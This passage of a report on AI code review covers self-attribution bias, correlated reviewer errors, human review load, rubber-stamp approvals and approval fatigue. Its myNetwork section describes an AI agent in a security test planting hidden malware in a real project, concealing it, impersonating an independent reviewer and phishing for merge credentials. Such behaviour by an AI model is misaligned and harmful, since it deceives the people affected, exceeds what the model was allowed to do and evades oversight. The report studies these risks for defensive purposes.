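| The same prompt | No | No | No |
| The same material | Removes only the earlier conversation | No | Adds new material |
| The author's explanation | Only if the team leaves it out | No | No, but can contradict the explanation |

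A reviewer with a fresh context starts a new conversation instead of continuing the one in which the agent wrote the change. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix real software faults and then rate their own patches. A model scored a randomly chosen working patch above a failing one 99% of the time when it saw the patches in a new conversation, 92% when it rated them later in the same conversation, and 89% when it wrote and rated a patch in one response.

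The bias was more dangerous for patches in which the model had followed a prompt injection. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch if the conversation presented it as the model's own earlier work. Letting the models reason more did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the problem seems to come from continuing the conversation. Starting a fresh context is an easy way to remove this bias, and the 99% result suggests that a model can recognise many of its own failed fixes, at least those that a project's tests would catch.

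Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a smaller benefit. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh review, so Song withdrew an earlier claim that the fresh review was better. The model also hadn't made the planted errors itself, and a fresh context should help most with a model's own errors.

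### A different model, prompt or explanation

Getting a second opinion from another company's model has only a small measured benefit. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same company agreed more on their wrong answers, by 2 to 7 percentage points on multiple-choice questions.

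Pairing a leading model with a much weaker one reduced the correlation to 0.07. Given their different error rates, such a pair would be wrong together on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for two leading models. However, the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time, so one used as an approver could refuse roughly a third of good changes. That is a serious drawback when the joint miss rate falls only slightly.

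In Hossain and colleagues' main test, judges given the same style of prompt were not measurably more correlated than judges given different styles. But the judges answered the same question under both styles, either by comparing two answers directly or by scoring each one first. Asking one reviewer to look for security flaws and another to check how the program handles bad input would be a bigger change and might help more.

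Giving the second reviewer a new prompt or model doesn't remove the influence of the author's explanation if both reviewers read it. In the shop, the fixing agent might describe a deleted login check as redundant. One reviewer could assess the code before seeing that description, and then check whether the two matched. Song's experiment gives weak support for this. A separate reviewer given context from the original work scored 23.8%, and one without it scored 28.6%, a difference just short of statistical significance. But a reviewer that doesn't know the purpose of a change can't tell whether the change achieves it. An attacker can also put the same misleading claim in the code's comments, which are harder to withhold.

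### Evidence from outside the model

Running the code gives reviewers evidence that does not depend on any model's opinion. If a test submits an order without logging in and the order goes through, the login check is broken, even if the explanation for removing it is convincing.

Dolcetti et al. (2026) found that models were very poor at detecting flaws in code but much better at fixing them when told which tests had failed or what vulnerabilities the code might contain. The study measured repair rather than approval, but it suggests that giving one reviewer test results may help a team more than adding another reviewer that only reads the code.

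It also matters who writes the tests. The shop's fixing agent didn't allow for a tab character in a postcode, so a test it wrote would probably have the same omission and try only spaces, and the faulty code would pass. A person, or a program that generates unusual inputs, is more likely to expose the mistake.

Conventional scanners, which search code for known patterns without running it, also make different errors from models. In Belozerov and colleagues' study, scanners had flagged all six flaws that the three models missed, but this was inevitable because the researchers counted only flaws that a scanner had found. The scanners also raised 141 warnings for the 56 real flaws, so a gate that blocked every warning would often block good code.

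A team can estimate how often its own reviewers fail together. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers, and used about 100 cases for some of their methods. The shop could plant 100 flaws and count how many both reviewers approve. If each misses 10%, independent reviewers would both approve about one flaw, while reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 would both approve five or six. These counts are too small for a precise estimate, but five shared misses would be strong evidence that the reviewers are not independent. The test would not cover kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant, which an attacker might look for.

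## Whether human review keeps its value as changes multiply

If AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, a team has a reason to want a person's approval too. But that approval is evidence that a change is good only if the person would probably have rejected a bad one, and reviewers may become less likely to do so as the number of changes grows.

### How much people can review

Reviewing Anthropic's 30,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take about 312 people working full time. But if 3,000 engineers shared the work, each would spend 50 minutes a day on it, so human review is still possible in principle at this volume.

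Few organisations have anything like that volume, and not every change needs five minutes. Review may take ten seconds for a spelling correction or an hour for a change to login code. At Bashi AI, Manji found a median of 6.5 approvals per engineer on days when the engineer approved anything. Spending half an hour on each would take a little over three hours, which is heavy but possible.

The number of changes per reviewer matters more than the total. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures pull requests per developer at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. In April 2026 the average active developer wrote about 44 pull requests. If each developer also reviewed 44, that would take under four hours a month at five minutes each, or about 22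 hours, nearly three working days, at half an hour each. By this rough estimate, the company had time for someone to glance at every change, but careful review of them all would have taken far longer.

### One company's reviews before and after

He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The approximate share of pull requests that received each kind of review changed as follows:

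| Kind of review | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review as before.

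Part of the fall in human review was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Tired or careless reviewers are another possible explanation, but reviewers did not neglect AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, and allowed for size, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing.

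*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds. Neither result suggests that people approve AI-written changes with little scrutiny once they begin a review. The larger problem at the company He and colleagues studied was the number of changes.

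Reviewing less had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is a problem for supporters of human approval, because if reviewers had been catching many obvious faults, less review should have let more of them through. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught those faults instead, or perhaps the silent approvals had never caught many.

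He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage. They had no data on incidents or on how hard the code had become to maintain, and counting reverts misses any flaw that nobody notices. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories.

### Approvals without comments

People approved changes without comment long before agents wrote most of them. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) studied pull requests from five large software projects. "LGTM" is short for "looks good to me", and the "smell" is a superficial review. They found that 64.7% of the pull requests had reviews without comments.

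An approval without comments can come from a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong, so Gön and colleagues examined reviews by hand. Superficial reviews were 3.5 times as frequent among those without comments. Developers also added more commits after approvals without comments, which is risky where the merge gate still counts an approval of an earlier version. A lack of comments is therefore a sign of a weaker review, but the study did not find that it led to more failed fixes, since the issues behind the changes were not significantly more likely to be reopened.

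Public records of agents' pull requests contain even less human comment. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and a person had visibly taken part in only 16%.

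In repositories where both agents and people had opened pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The low overall rate of human review for agents' pull requests therefore seems to owe more to which repositories use agents than to reviewers ignoring what agents write.

People did comment differently on agents' pull requests. In those repositories, about 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Someone who gives such an instruction may have studied the code or may only have seen that a test failed.

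Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they could not tell a silent approval from no review at all. By that rule, about half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company would count as unreviewed by a person, although somebody had approved each one. The rule also overcounts human review, because it includes comments that contained only "lgtm" or "thanks". *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of 4,762 AI-generated pull requests with no discussion, likewise notes that without comments it is hard to know why anyone accepted or rejected them.

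### What review adds

Records of this kind can show how often people review, but not what their reviews achieve. To find that out, Manji asked each of the two engineers at Bashi AI for a case in which their review had changed the outcome and one in which it had added little.

The two engineers gave similar accounts of when review was useful. One said that useful reviews tested a claim against real data, while the least useful "only re-confirmed" what the automated tests had already shown. The other said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff (the lines a change adds and removes), such as boundary values, the extreme inputs at which programs often fail. This engineer said that review added little when they read only the diff, "like a model would".

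In one of the first engineer's examples, an agent's pull request had passed its automated tests, but only by luck, as one of those tests failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. The change was fixed before it merged. Rereading the change would not have revealed how often the test failed.

Two people gave these views in answer to questions from their technical lead. The views fit the finding that AI reviewers benefit from test results, but they can't show how often such checks change an outcome elsewhere.

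The engineers also differed in how much they read. One gave a rating of three out of five, and the other four, when asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' work. The engineer who gave the lower rating has AI agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides. This leaves more time for the kind of testing both engineers value, but the engineer may never learn of a flaw the agents overlook.

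Even when a reviewer's judgement is sound, the approval process can fail to enforce it. The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a related fault that would let a wrong figure pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants a condition met has to withhold approval until it is.

Some review rules require approvals that carry almost no information. The gate at Bashi AI requires a new approval after every update from the main branch, even if the proposed change is the same. One engineer described re-approving as "close to zero effort". The rule closes a real gap, but it also gets people used to approving without looking.

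In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of whoever had prompted the AI, but described much the same range of checks for both. Their actual reviews may be less thorough than the ones they described.

### The myNetwork incident

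In July 2026 human reviewers faced a deliberate attack by an AI agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had told several models to attack a simulated network. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks, so the conditions were unlike ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

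In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened a pull request containing hidden malware on myNetwork, a real open-source network scanner. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent had wrongly concluded that the project's developer was connected to its target in the simulation.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the pull request and posted a warning. The agent insisted that the change was harmless and altered the code to hide what it had done. It then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany who had reviewed the change independently and wanted it merged.

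Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He had run the code in an isolated environment and assessed it with help from Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and he stuck to his conclusion. The maintainer agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI has found no resulting harm.

Human refusal and the separation of authority from analysis both worked here. The agent could write code and argue for it, but it could not merge, so it had to persuade someone who could. It also sent the maintainer phishing emails, some of them meant to steal the login it needed to merge the change itself. If it had already held that login, it could have merged the change without winning its argument with Demir.

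The defence was fragile, though. In its summary, AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code, but Reuters reports that Demir raised the alarm and the maintainer came to agree with him. Reuters couldn't reach the maintainer, and nobody has publicly established whether the change would have been merged without the warning. Demir had no duty to review it. He was looking for projects that would improve his chances of an internship, and he nearly believed he was wrong. AISI concludes that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance" instead of a reliable technical barrier.

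The second account made it look as if two people disagreed with Demir, when he was arguing with one agent. A maintainer who decided by counting supporters would have sided with the attacker. Running the code gave Demir evidence that did not depend on who sounded more convincing, much as the engineers at Bashi AI would have predicted.

A single incident can't show how often people catch such attacks, because the ones they miss may stay hidden. To catch another attack this way, a busy project would need someone to become suspicious, spend time on one pull request among many, and keep objecting when others call the objection mistaken.

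### Approval fatigue

The best measurements of how attention declines come from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks its user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention on its own, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too.

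To test whether people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly. Even at the start, testers approved about five in six of them, so shorter sessions would have solved only a small part of the problem.

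These results can be used to estimate how much human approval reduces risk. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, and that people approve every safe command and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About 0.9% of the commands they approve would be dangerous, compared with 1% before review. An automated check that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and allowed all the safe ones would reduce this to about 0.1%.

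Adding human review to the automated check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Blocking every command that the check flagged or a tester refused would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to merging. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. A prompt also interrupts a task the user wants to finish, whereas a reviewer who opens a pull request has at least set out to review something. Anthropic, which sells the product it tested, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. In an earlier test, its automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

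Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove the safeguard. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. The equivalent at a merge gate is an administrator suspending the approval rule because it is holding up work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about taste or priorities rather than danger, but the difference still suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones.

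### Everything, a sample or the riskiest changes

A team with limited time can have people review every change briefly, review a random sample carefully, or review only the changes that seem most dangerous. In an invented example, the online shop's agents propose 1,000 changes in a month, ten of them harmful, and its engineers have 50 hours to review them. A three-minute review catches a harmful change 15% of the time, and a 15-minute review does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average number of harmful changes caught under each choice. In the middle column, the risk rating places seven of the ten harmful changes among the riskiest 200. In the last column, an attacker has made all ten look routine.

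| Policy | Risk rating works fairly well | Attacker makes harm look routine |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 changes, 3 minutes each | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A random 200, 15 minutes each | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The riskiest 200, 15 minutes each | 4.2 | 0 |

Reviewers who check every change miss the faults that take time to find. Three minutes per change is too short to run the code or try unusual inputs, which the Bashi AI engineers thought were the most useful parts of review. If reviewers tire as Anthropic's testers seem to have done, they would also catch less than 15% of the faults by the end of a long queue.

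Random sampling misses most harmful changes because reviewers don't open them, but an attacker can't avoid it by disguising a change. It also works better against an attack that needs several changes. In the example, each harmful change has a 12% chance of discovery, but reviewers have about a 47% chance of finding at least one of five.

Reviewing by risk does best if the ratings are reasonably good. In this example, it beats reviewing everything if at least three of the ten harmful changes are in the group that people review. But a single rating error can completely remove human review of a change, as could happen with the Claude Code team's risk tiers.

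The shop could combine the approaches by spending most of its review time on the riskiest changes and the rest on a random sample of the others. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The sample would reveal common mistakes in the risk rating fairly soon, but rare ones would take longer to find. If three harmful changes remained among 840 low-risk ones each month, a monthly sample of 40 would include one about once every seven months, and the reviewer might still miss it.

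The shop could learn more quickly by planting flawed pull requests in its engineers' queue, as it might for its AI reviewers, and blocking them from merging. Some should arrive late in the day and some should come with a confident explanation, since reviewers are most likely to approve a flawed change under those conditions.
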